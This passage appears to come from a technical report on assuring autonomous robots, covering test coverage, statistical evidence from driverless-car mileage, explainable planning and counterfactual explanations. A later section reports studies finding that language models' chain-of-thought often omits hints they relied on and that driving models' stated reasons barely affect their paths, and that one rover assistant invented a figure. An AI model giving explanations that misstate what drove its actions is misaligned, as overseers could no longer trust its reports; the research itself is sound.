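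A team could run 808 tests, but Winikoff stressed that branch coverage is only the accepted minimum even for ordinary software. An agent's surroundings also depend on what it did earlier. Suppose that in one test the lift fails and the robot uses the ramp successfully, and in another the robot starts with a low battery and takes the lift. Together the tests cover both routes and both battery levels, but neither covers a delivery in which the robot waits for a broken lift, runs down its battery and then stops halfway up the ramp.

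Covering every path would not be enough either, because one path can behave differently for different values of the data. The robot's rule at the blind corner is to creep after an alarm and go at full speed after a clear reading. Two tests cover both branches of this rule and, for a single crossing, both paths. But the full-speed test has only about a one in nine thousand chance of ending in a collision, so it would almost certainly not reveal that a collision is possible.

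The tester also has to decide what counts as a pass. Winikoff and Cranefield pointed out that an agent can achieve its goal and still behave incorrectly, as when a traffic controller achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. An agent can also behave correctly and fail to achieve its goal, as when a delivery robot gives up because a bed is blocking the only corridor.

### Tracing a crash to a decision

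When a test ends in a crash, the engineers need to know which decision to correct, and it is often not the last one. In 2025, Chaahat Jain and co-authors introduced a procedure for finding that decision in policies that a robot has learned from experience. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes the procedure and improves its central step.

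The procedure first searches for a run in which the policy fails. It then checks whether each state in that run is safe, meaning that some policy, not necessarily the one under test, could avoid failure from there whatever happens next. A fault is a decision made in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one.

Suppose the delivery robot runs into a parked trolley at one metre per second. The log shows it 1.2 metres from the trolley, then 0.8 metres, then 0.4 metres, always at that speed. It needs half a metre to stop, so it could still have stopped at 0.8 metres but not at 0.4. The fault is therefore the decision at 0.8 metres to keep going, and training the robot to brake at 0.4 metres would not have prevented the crash.

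In this example, a braking formula is enough to classify each state. In general, classifying the states in the run requires solving a planning problem for each one, and the choice of algorithm matters.

| Algorithm | How it works | Time in the worst case | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TarjanSafe (2025) | Searches forward for a safe policy, backing up when an action may lead to failure | Exponential in the size of the model | May explore the same states again and again |
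| Prop-U (2026) | Works backwards from all the failure states | Proportional to the number of transitions | Has to list the failure states, and runs out of memory |
| iPI (2026) | Starts with one policy and changes it wherever it proves unsafe | Polynomial in the size of the model | May need many rounds of changes |

TarjanSafe is often fast because it can stop as soon as it finds a safe policy. Schmalz and Jain built a family of problems on which it is very slow. The problem with 40 layers has only 82 states, but more than a trillion paths run through them, and TarjanSafe has to follow every one. Their own algorithm, iPI, also stops at the first safe policy. Each round that finds the current policy unsafe marks at least one more state as unsafe, so there can be no more rounds than states.

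The experiments tested policies that were small neural networks, on problems with up to 80 whole-number variables. iPI classified almost every state within a second. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the problems from 2025. But on a new problem modelled on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to keep flying between obstacles for ever, the time TarjanSafe needed to confirm that a state was safe grew exponentially faster than the time iPI needed. The two performed alike on unsafe states, because an algorithm can often show that a state is unsafe without following every path.

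The method would give an odd result at the blind corner, because it assumes that the robot can see the complete state and it ignores probabilities. If the robot hits somebody after a clear reading, the method labels full speed as a fault, because creeping would have been safe. But the robot did not know that anyone was there, and the hospital's rule allowed the risk. Repairing everything the method labels this way would produce a robot that always creeps. The method suits failures like the one with the trolley, where the robot had the information it needed and chose badly.

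The search may also find no failing run when failures are as rare as they were for one of the CartPole policies.

### How many clean crossings are enough

If the engineers test at random and see no failures, they can at least put a number on what they have learned. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, use this formula:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

R is the probability that one trial succeeds, n is the number of independent trials without a failure, and C is the confidence that the true reliability is at least R. Setting C to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(R). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

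| Claim about the corner | Clean crossings needed | Time at 200 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 0.1% per crossing | 3,000 | 15 days |
| At most 0.02% (the hospital's rule) | 15,000 | 75 days |
| At most 0.00017% (1% in thirty days) | 1.8 million | 24 years |
| At most one in a million | 3 million | 41 years |

In the model, the policy with three clear readings provably achieves one in a million. Confirming that figure by testing alone would take longer than the robot and the ward would remain in use.

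Even the 75-day test is harder than it looks. The policy with a single reading has an overall risk of 0.01% per crossing, half the limit, so it should pass, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 crossings without a collision. After one collision, the engineers would need a total of about 23,700 crossings to support the same limit, and after two, about 31,500. Crossings on which the robot creeps also provide no evidence about full speed, so the robot needs 80 days to collect 15,000 crossings at full speed. The formula also assumes independent trials, so 200 crossings of an empty corridor on one quiet night should count as fewer than 200 trials.

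Engineers would not run this test on patients, because a failed trial means the robot has hit someone. They could instead place a padded dummy behind the corner on every trial. Somebody is there on only 2% of real crossings, so using the dummy makes every trial one in which a collision is possible. The hospital's rule then allows a collision on at most about 0.93% of trials, and 320 trials without a collision would support the claim that the robot meets this limit. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended accelerated tests and simulations to supplement driving on real roads. However, this shortcut depends on the 2% figure being right and on the dummy looking like a patient to the sensor.

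The hospital could also test the sensor separately. For its first weeks, the robot would creep round every corner and record what the sensor showed each time it met someone. It would meet about four people a day, or 100 in 25 days. If the sensor had missed ten of them, the cautious calculation based on the Clopper–Pearson interval would narrowly permit full speed. That calculation assumes a 5% chance of a hit, so the engineers would still need to check that figure with the dummy.

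### What driverless cars have shown

Road vehicles provide the most evidence on autonomous machines working among the public. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

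Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death, but Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

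The evidence is strong for injuries. The table compares the approximate number of crashes over Waymo's mileage with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles of driving. Waymo's reduction is 82%, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

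These are the company's own comparisons, and companies have to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, adjusted the self-driving count instead. Its researchers read the reports on 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from several companies and kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The two studies draw on many of the same crash reports, so they are not fully independent. Still, the two corrections gave nearly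 the same reduction in injuries, so the result probably doesn't depend on how the researchers counted.

The average combines cities with different results. IIHS found a crash rate 76% below human drivers' rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Some crashes also depend largely on other drivers. According to *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS results, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

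Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they do not disclose their mileage. *Rise of the machines* adds that reading crash reports one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow. A hospital buying a delivery robot would have a similar problem if the manufacturer published accidents but not crossings. If both figures were available, hospitals could pool their evidence. A hundred hospitals with 200 crossings a day each would reach three million crossings in five months, instead of the 41 years one hospital would need, provided that their corners and patients were alike.

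RAND wanted to know how to establish that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. Most of Waymo's evidence comes from miles its cars drove while already carrying passengers, so somebody had to approve the cars before that evidence existed. Waymo bases that decision on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It uses the crash data as a later check.

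### New software and new surroundings

The RAND calculation assumes that the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same while the miles add up, but in practice both change. Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list.

Suppose the manufacturer updates the delivery robot's software every month. Each version makes 6,000 crossings. Even if all of them are clean, they support only the claim that the risk is at most 0.05%, two and a half times the hospital's limit, so no version runs long enough to show that it obeys the rule. The engineers can add up the crossings of successive versions only if they have grounds to believe that the updates did not make the robot more dangerous. They can easily believe this of a new battery display, but after an update to the software that detects people, they should restart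 the count from zero or at least repeat the trials with the dummy.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software and hardware. The company acknowledges this and says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. The total therefore describes the fleet's history better than it describes the version now on the road. Most of the miles are recent, which makes the total more relevant to the current version, but a fault in the latest update could cause several crashes before it showed in the average. CBT News, a trade publication, notes that Waymo is moving into new cities despite repeated recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents.

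New places raise the same problem. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities in the data also have no appreciable snow, so the record is little evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

A robot's surroundings can change even if the hospital does not move it. If somebody is behind the corner on 5% of crossings during visiting hours instead of 2%, then 15,000 clean crossings from the quieter hours support only the claim that the risk during visiting hours is below about 0.05%. The engineers would have to count crossings during visiting hours separately, and if these make up a quarter of the day's crossings, the 75-day test would take 300 days.

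## Getting an explanation out of a planner

When tests cannot cover every situation, a safety officer can also ask why the robot made a particular choice. An engineer can look for the answer by changing one thing and repeating the planner's comparison of possible actions.

### Six questions about a plan

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions people are likely to ask. The table applies them to the delivery robot.

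| Question | Example | What an answer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you do that? | Why did you stop at the linen room? | The later action that the stop makes possible |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Why didn't you creep round the corner? | The plan that would have followed from creeping |
| Why is your choice safer, cheaper or more efficient than mine? | Why is the east corridor safer than the lift? | Both plans, scored on the measure the user cares about |
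| Why can't you do that? | Why can't you reach the ward in ten minutes? | The condition that fails, or the reason no plan exists |
| Why do you need a new plan now? | Why did you turn round? | The fact that the old plan relied on and that has changed |
| Why don't you need a new plan now? | Why carry on when a bed is in the way? | A check that the rest of the plan still works |

Fox and colleagues warned against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal". People who ask why the robot did one thing often expected it to do another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports a study in which people asked about plans for three small problems, and the vast majority of their questions compared the plan with an alternative. Most methods therefore explain why the robot chose one action rather than a named alternative, which is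 called a contrastive explanation.

Such explanations are also short. In the computational tests in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), their median length did not grow as the full explanation got longer. They work only if they compare the robot's action with the alternative the user had in mind, so it is safest to have the user name that alternative.

A question about safety can rest on a false assumption. If a nurse asks why full speed is safer than creeping, the robot should answer that it isn't safer, and that the planner chose it because it is faster and its risk is under the limit. Fox and colleagues noted that a user may judge a plan by a different measure from the one the planner used, and that the answer may then be to point out the difference. If the robot replied only that full speed was "better", the nurse might take that to mean safer.

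### Replanning with the user's choice

Fox and colleagues proposed comparing a plan with an alternative by running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the user's action, and replanning from the resulting state. Their validator, VAL, then simulates both plans and scores them on a chosen measure, which can be one that the planner did not optimise. This is useful because many planners can minimise finishing time but few can minimise anything else.

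One test of the idea used a problem with two planetary rovers. The original plan took 53 time units, and an imagined user asked why Rover 0, rather than Rover 1, collected a rock sample. When Rover 0 was forbidden to take that sample, the planner produced a plan of 63 units in which Rover 1 did everything. The user then asked why. Forced to use Rover 0 somewhere, the planner sent it on a pointless trip. When Rover 0 had to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan.

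The underlying reason was that Rover 0 could not reach the soil site and lacked the right camera for the one photograph. Replanning showed the drawbacks of the user's alternative, but the researchers had to look at the problem description to find out what caused them.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that applies the method using an existing planner. The program turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the model and has the same planner solve the new problem. It then validates the new plan against the original model, so the user does not have to trust the altered model. It also lists which actions were kept, removed and added, and the difference in plan cost.

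### When the planner undoes the user's action

The planner may satisfy the constraint without doing what the user meant. In Cashmore and colleagues' warehouse example, a robot named Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and another robot, Jerry, collects it later. The user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. In the new plan, Tom picks up the pallet and immediately puts it down again, and Jerry delivers it as before. This plan takes 23.5 time units, up from 20.0 for the original. The user then requires Tom to unload the pallet at its destination, and the time falls to 21.5. Having Tom deliver the pallet therefore adds 1.5 units to the original plan, rather than the 3.5 implied by the first comparison.

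Fox and colleagues had foreseen this problem. They suggested forbidding the planner to return to the state where the user's action was inserted, but the planner can still rejoin its old plan a few steps later. In that case, the explanation can compare the costs of the two plans up to the point where they meet. The planner may also reach a different goal or find no plan. Cashmore and colleagues proposed checking whether the inserted action contributes to the goal and, if it doesn't, searching again. They doubted that any constraint could guarantee in advance that the action would contribute.

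The same thing could happen at the blind corner. Suppose the planner sets the robot's speed ten times a second. If an engineer changes one decision to "creep", the robot creeps for a tenth of a second and then speeds up, so the comparison shows almost no difference in time or risk. To answer the nurse's question, the engineer has to make the robot creep for the whole crossing.

A user's alternative can also look worse than it is because the planner planned it badly. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues gave a planner ten seconds to find an arm movement past a table. When they asked why it had not gone round the left side, their program reran the search and found such a route after about 30 seconds, so the correct explanation was that the planner had run out of time. An engineer who compares two plans should therefore give the planner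 enough time for both.

### Choices made under uncertainty

Cashmore and colleagues assumed that the model was correct and contained no uncertainty. A POMDP planner chooses actions based on a belief, so its explanation has to include that belief and the outcomes the planner expected. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2016 method that inserts the POMDP's expected reward, outcome probabilities and observations into template sentences. For the delivery robot, a template could produce "The sensor read clear, so the chance of a person is 0.21%". This gives the user the planner's numbers but no comparison with an alternative.

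In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) added the comparison between the robot's policy and an alternative. Their robot searches a grid for a missing person while its battery runs down, and the robot earns a small extra reward for visiting a place of interest. The user draws another path, and the program calculates what the robot's policy and the user's alternative would each achieve on average over all the places where the person might be.

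The program does this with feature expectations. A feature is something that matters to the reward, such as finding the person. Its expectation is the average number of times it occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. If μᵢ is the expectation of feature i and αᵢ is its reward, the value of a policy is

V = α₁μ₁ + α₂μ₂ + … + αₙμₙ

This separates how often something happens from the value it has in the planner. In one case, finding the person had a value of 500 and visiting the place of interest had a value of 3.

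| | Place of interest | Person found | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 366 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150 |

The user drew the path after learning where the person was. In that run, the path would have scored 334, compared with 270 for the planner's policy, even though it was less than half as good on average. A collision at the corner could cause the same confusion, because everyone would then know that somebody was there, whereas the planner had put the probability at 0.21%. A fair explanation has to use the belief the robot held when it chose its action, so the robot must keep a record of that belief.

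Kraske and colleagues worked through two cases and did not test the explanations on users. They wrote the final sentences by hand. Their comparison may underrate what the user had in mind because it treats the user's path as fixed, whereas a real searcher would change direction after seeing a clue.

The delivery robot's policies are easy to compare in this way. The table gives averages for 10,000 crossings.

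| Policy | Collisions | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creep only after an alarm | 1 | 45 minutes |
| Always creep | 0 | 11 hours |
| Always go at full speed | 10 | none |

The safety officer can now see that avoiding one collision by always creeping would take about ten extra hours of robot time, and can decide whether the hospital's limit makes sense. *Towards Temporally Uncertain Explainable AI Planning* (Murray, Krarup and Cashmore) proposes showing such trade-offs as a curve. The curve gives the lowest cost at each level of risk for plans whose actions take an uncertain amount of time, so the user does not have to ask about alternatives one by one.

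Policies with memory are harder to display. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) rewrites such policies as small decision trees without changing what the robot does. The authors still had to work out an intuitive explanation from each tree by hand and called the trees a first technical step.

### What would have changed the choice

A user may also want to know how close the robot came to choosing differently. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to another choice. Stein's *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* produces such explanations for a robot looking for a destination in a building it has only partly seen. For each unexplored opening, a neural network uses a camera image to estimate the probability that the opening leads to the destination, how far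 the robot would travel to get there if it does, and how far it would travel to find out if it doesn't. The planner combines these estimates and picks the opening with the lowest expected travel distance.

When someone asks why the robot didn't choose another opening, the program adjusts the network in small steps until the planner selects that opening. It then reports how the most important estimates, usually four, changed. An explanation might be that the robot would have taken the right-hand corridor if the network had estimated a higher chance of that corridor leading to the destination and a lower chance for the left-hand one.

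Stein measured the quality of the explanations by how much they improved the robot's navigation. In 1,000 simulated trials based on university floor plans, a robot using a network trained with the same procedure took routes 9.1% shorter than a simple planner's, compared with 5.1% shorter without that procedure. Stein then took the 50 trials in which the trained robot did worst against the simple planner and applied the changes described in an explanation. The average distance fell from 124 to 94, which was still longer than the simple planner's 85. The explanations therefore contain information that can correct the robot, but no people took part, so the study did not test whether a person could use it.

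Stein also warned that the network may plan better if it overstates some probabilities. The explanation would then give the number the planner used, but it would mislead a user who took that number as an accurate estimate about the building.

Counterfactual explanations are especially simple when a decision depends on a threshold. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) uses a robot that runs memory exercises. The robot runs on a behaviour tree, a branching program that repeatedly checks conditions and starts actions. If a carer asks why the robot ended an exercise instead of repeating the sequence, the explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The explanation program finds this answer by modelling which variables affect which decisions, then searching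 the model for changes that lead to the other choice.

For the delivery robot, such an explanation is: "I went at full speed because the sensor read clear, which put the collision risk at 0.0107%, below the 0.02% limit. I would have crept if the sensor missed more than about 19% of people."

To find the 19%, let m be the sensor's miss rate and keep everything else the same. The robot switches to creeping where the risk after a clear reading equals the limit:

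0.05 × 0.02m / (0.02m + 0.931) = 0.0002

Dividing both sides by 0.05 gives 0.02m / (0.02m + 0.931) = 0.004. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in m gives 0.01992m = 0.003724, so m = 0.187, or about 19%.

The same equation gives a threshold for every other number in the model.

| Fact | Value in the model | The robot would creep above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor's miss rate | 10% | 18.7% |
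| Chance of a person at the corner | 2% | 3.7% |
| Chance of a hit at full speed | 5% | 9.3% |
| Sensor's false-alarm rate | 5% | 49% |

All four thresholds are correct, but some are more useful to a nurse than others. A nurse who knows that the corridor fills up during visiting hours could object to the 2%, but few nurses will know how often the sensor misses people. The program should therefore choose facts that the listener can check. It should also round in the cautious direction. A sensor that missed 18.9% of people would break the limit, but someone told "about 19%" might accept it. "More than about 18%" would be safer.

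### Explaining why no safe plan exists

Sometimes the planner has no plan to explain. If an action is unavailable because one of its preconditions is false, a validator can identify that precondition. Fox and colleagues found it much harder to explain why an available action makes the goal impossible, or why the goal was impossible from the start. A model checker can prove that no plan exists, but a long list of failed possibilities does not show a safety officer what to change.

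*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses conflicts between goals as explanations. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that the planner cannot achieve together, but if the user drops any one of them, it can achieve the rest. Suppose the hospital sets three goals for the corner: at most a 1% chance of a collision in thirty days, an average delay of at most one second per crossing, and only one sensor reading per crossing. To meet the delay goal, the robot has to take at least three quarters of its crossings at full speed. With only one reading per crossing, the chance of a collision in thirty days is then at least 38%, so no policy meets all three goals.

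The hospital could resolve the conflict by dropping any one of the rules:

| Rule dropped | What the robot could do |
| --- | --- |
| One reading per crossing | Take up to three readings, with an average delay of about 0.8 seconds if each extra reading takes a tenth of a second |
| Average delay of one second | Creep every time |
| Monthly collision limit | Creep only after an alarm |

An explanation program might offer all three as equally good. The safety officer should mark the collision limit as fixed, so that the program suggests only the first two.

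Another approach looks for a step that every plan needs and none can achieve. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) looks for a subgoal that the planner cannot reach, because people tend to break problems into subgoals. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for unreachable points that every route to the goal must pass through. If the only way to a ward is through a locked door, the program can identify the door as the obstacle. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes explaining unsolvable problems as a largely open problem.

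Brandão and colleagues' program tries different combinations of constraints and reports which ones to relax. When a robot could not reach a water tap, the program reported that it would succeed if a certain speed limit were removed and the target were moved 15 centimetres. It considered only solutions that still avoided collisions. The researchers showed their explanations to 29 experienced roboticists, who gave each type a median satisfaction score of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for the planners they normally used. The researchers did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone fix a plan.

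A planner can also fail when a plan exists. In another of Brandão and colleagues' tests, the search failed from a poor first guess but succeeded from a different one. A robot should report that no safe plan exists only if it has a proof, and otherwise it should report that it did not find one.

### Robots with several components

The delivery robot's explanation begins with a sensor reading of "clear". The planner cannot explain that reading, because another program processed the image. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* proposes giving each component its own explainer and its own record of what it did. A single interface takes the user's questions, passes them to the right explainers and combines the answers.

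Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it had not stopped for a pedestrian. The car first answers that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks further about part of that answer and eventually learns that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian, who was partly hidden behind packages. The planner's explanation alone would have made the crash look like a hard choice between two collisions.

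For this to work, each part of an answer must be traceable to the component that supplied it. Recording which component chose an action the robot took is fairly easy. Contrastive questions are harder because they depend on finding out which component could have chosen an action the robot didn't take. Complete records may also take up too much storage, and investigators need to know that nobody has altered them. Winikoff presented a design and a list of open problems, not a tested system.

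### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation gives the considerations that actually determined the choice. An engineer can test this by changing a fact that the explanation cites, replanning, and checking whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. The delivery robot's explanation passes:

| Change to the model or reading | Choice the explanation implies | Collision risk at full speed | Choice after replanning |
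| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | full speed | 0.0107% | full speed |
| Miss rate of 18% | full speed | 0.0193% | full speed |
| Miss rate of 20% | creep | 0.0214% | creep |
| Alarm instead of a clear reading | creep | 1.34% | creep |

Suppose a programmer adds a rule that a late robot always takes the corner at full speed after a clear reading. A late robot might give the same explanation, with every number correct. But when the engineer raises the miss rate to 20%, the robot still goes at full speed, so the explanation fails the test. The explanation would pass if the engineer tested an on-time robot. The engineer should therefore recreate the original situation and also vary facts that the explanation leaves out, such as whether the robot is late.

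The test has to run the robot's own planning software. If the explanation program uses a separate copy of the risk formula and the engineer tests its explanations against that copy, they will match whatever the robot does.

Planners that rely on random simulations need repeated tests. Suppose the planner estimates the risk from 10,000 simulated crossings after a clear reading, and allows full speed if it counts no more than two collisions. With a miss rate of 20% it should creep, but the expected number of collisions is only 2.1, so it will choose full speed about 64% of the time. With the original miss rate, it will creep about 9% of the time even though full speed is within the limit. A single replanning run could therefore mislead the engineer about whether an explanation is faithful. The engineer has to replan many times and compare how often the robot makes each choice. The robot's explanation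 should also mention that its choice depends partly on chance.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that plans for a robot can also write out its reasons before it acts, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text resembles an explanation from a planner, but the model produces it by predicting text, and it need not describe the computation that led to the action. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that the model can write rationales, not what drove a decision.

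Researchers can apply much the same test of faithfulness to a language model. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which they change the factors given as decisive in the chain of thought and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. In another version, they add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models may keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

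Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, and adds that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A hint lets a model skip the reasoning, so tests with hints may underestimate how faithful its reasoning is on hard problems.

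The most relevant evidence for robots comes from driving. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text and a planned path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same but edited the model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by rewording the text and compared the remaining movement with the effect of blanking the cameras.

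In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had on average 3.3% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots had 15.7% of that effect, so the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19%.

A driving model may well be safer if a false sentence does not affect its path when its cameras show a pedestrian. But this also means that the sentence does not control the path, so a safety officer cannot treat the sentence as the reason for the path.

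Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models moved in the direction they had stated, with no editing.

| Model and test set | Path followed the stated direction | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, perhaps partly because the test looked only at where the path ended. A car can move left around a parked truck, as stated, and then return to the middle of its lane without ending up further left. AutoVLA's statements usually matched its path, but editing them had little effect, so a statement can predict an action correctly without having caused it.

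*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave the model reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had its camera images or a record of its recent motion. The benchmark found that the reasoning had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a moderate effect. The two studies used different edits and measures, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in both, the cameras mattered far more than the text.

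Some mismatches are easy to spot. *dVLM-AD* (2025) describes driving models that produced an explanation describing a stop alongside a plan to accelerate. A monitor can reject such plans, and training can make them rarer. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) proves that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model's explanation could match its action even if the model computed the action in some other way. The paper also compares two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 driving scenes. Further training often improved the planned path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

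### A language model that explains a separate planner

It is safer to let an ordinary planner choose the plan and to use the language model only to answer questions about it. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, built an assistant that works this way for a simulated lunar rover. The rover has to drill at three sites and reach its exit point within 24 hours, but it cannot fully predict how fast it will travel. When a scientist asks what would happen if the rover visited the sites in another order, the assistant reruns the planner with that order and reports the result.

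The researchers prepared 115 questions. When the assistant had access to the planner and the mission documents, 90.9% of the factual claims in its answers agreed with its sources. The same language model without these aids scored 26.7%. A second language model scored the answers, and its judgements agreed with the researchers' on 87.8% of a sample of 50 answers.

The remaining errors can be hard to notice. When somebody asked how much time was left under the 24-hour limit, one version of the assistant added that a stretch of the route contributed 1.4 hours, a figure that none of its tools had produced. The assistant was reliable when it looked up a number or ran the planner, but it answered questions such as "why does the path do that?" inconsistently. Asked in different words how the planner weighed the amount of ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and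 sometimes invented a rule.

The 90.9% measures whether the claims agree with the sources, which is a weaker test than whether the stated reason determined the route. The researchers told the assistant to use the scientists' vocabulary and not to mention reward functions, although the planner chooses its route by maximising a reward. This may make the answers easier to read, but they can leave out the reward that decided the route.

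Love and colleagues found that their own method for explaining behaviour trees was more accurate and faster than a language model. For the delivery robot, a program should therefore calculate the risk, the limit and the threshold from the planner's model. A language model can help the nurse phrase the question and can put the answer into plain words, as long as another program checks every number in the answer against the calculation.

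## What an explanation can replace and what it cannot

Suppose the hospital has no proof that covers the delivery robot's whole route, but the planner can faithfully explain any single choice. Even the researchers who come closest to arguing that enough good explanations can make up for the missing proof leave a place for verification. They differ on what explanations add to it.

### The case for explanation as evidence

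*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) deals with military systems that can behave in too many ways to test exhaustively. It proposes to "verify" that a system deserves trust by making it transparent, so that designers, testers and users can each learn what the system is for, how it reaches decisions, what it can sense and when it is likely to fail. Training would then "validate" that trust in varied scenarios, including some with poor communications or conflicting goals. For example, a hospital's safety officer might practise with the robot at the blind corner when the corridor is quiet, when it is crowded and when a trolley blocks the sensor.

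"Verify" has a weaker meaning here than in formal verification, because a person can understand a robot without having shown that it meets a specification. Lyons and colleagues wrote that existing requirements for verification and certification still apply, and hoped that their new requirements would add to these and perhaps reduce the work. They also wanted the system to check its own behaviour against fixed constraints while it runs, much as a shield does. Like other tests, the scenario training will probably miss rare collisions.

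In *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2018) named three prerequisites for appropriate trust: explanation, verification and validation, and recourse, meaning some way to compensate people the system harms. Winikoff held that all three are necessary, so a good explanation cannot make up for absent verification. An explanation can help with recourse, because a record of why the robot acted may serve as evidence in a claim. Recourse makes it reasonable to rely on a system that sometimes fails. In an article for The Conversation, Winikoff called such prerequisites educated guesses, because nobody had yet run the experiments to test them.

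Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, went furthest towards treating proof and explanation as the same kind of thing. Israelsen argued that verified, certified and explainable systems share the high-level aim of letting users trust the system to operate in a certain way and treat it accordingly, and used "assurance" for any property or behaviour of the system that affects this trust. In *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, a later version of the survey, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) separated "hard" assurances, such as formal evidence for certification, from "soft" ones meant to influence a user, and surveyed only the soft ones. They added that a formal result can become a soft assurance if someone presents it to the user. In one system they describe, a person gives a robot instructions in structured English. The system either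 builds a controller that provably follows them or explains which ones it cannot satisfy.

Proof and explanation may share an aim, but they are not interchangeable. An explanation can prevent an unsafe action only if somebody reads it, while a shield blocks the action whether or not anybody trusts it.

### One crossing or every crossing

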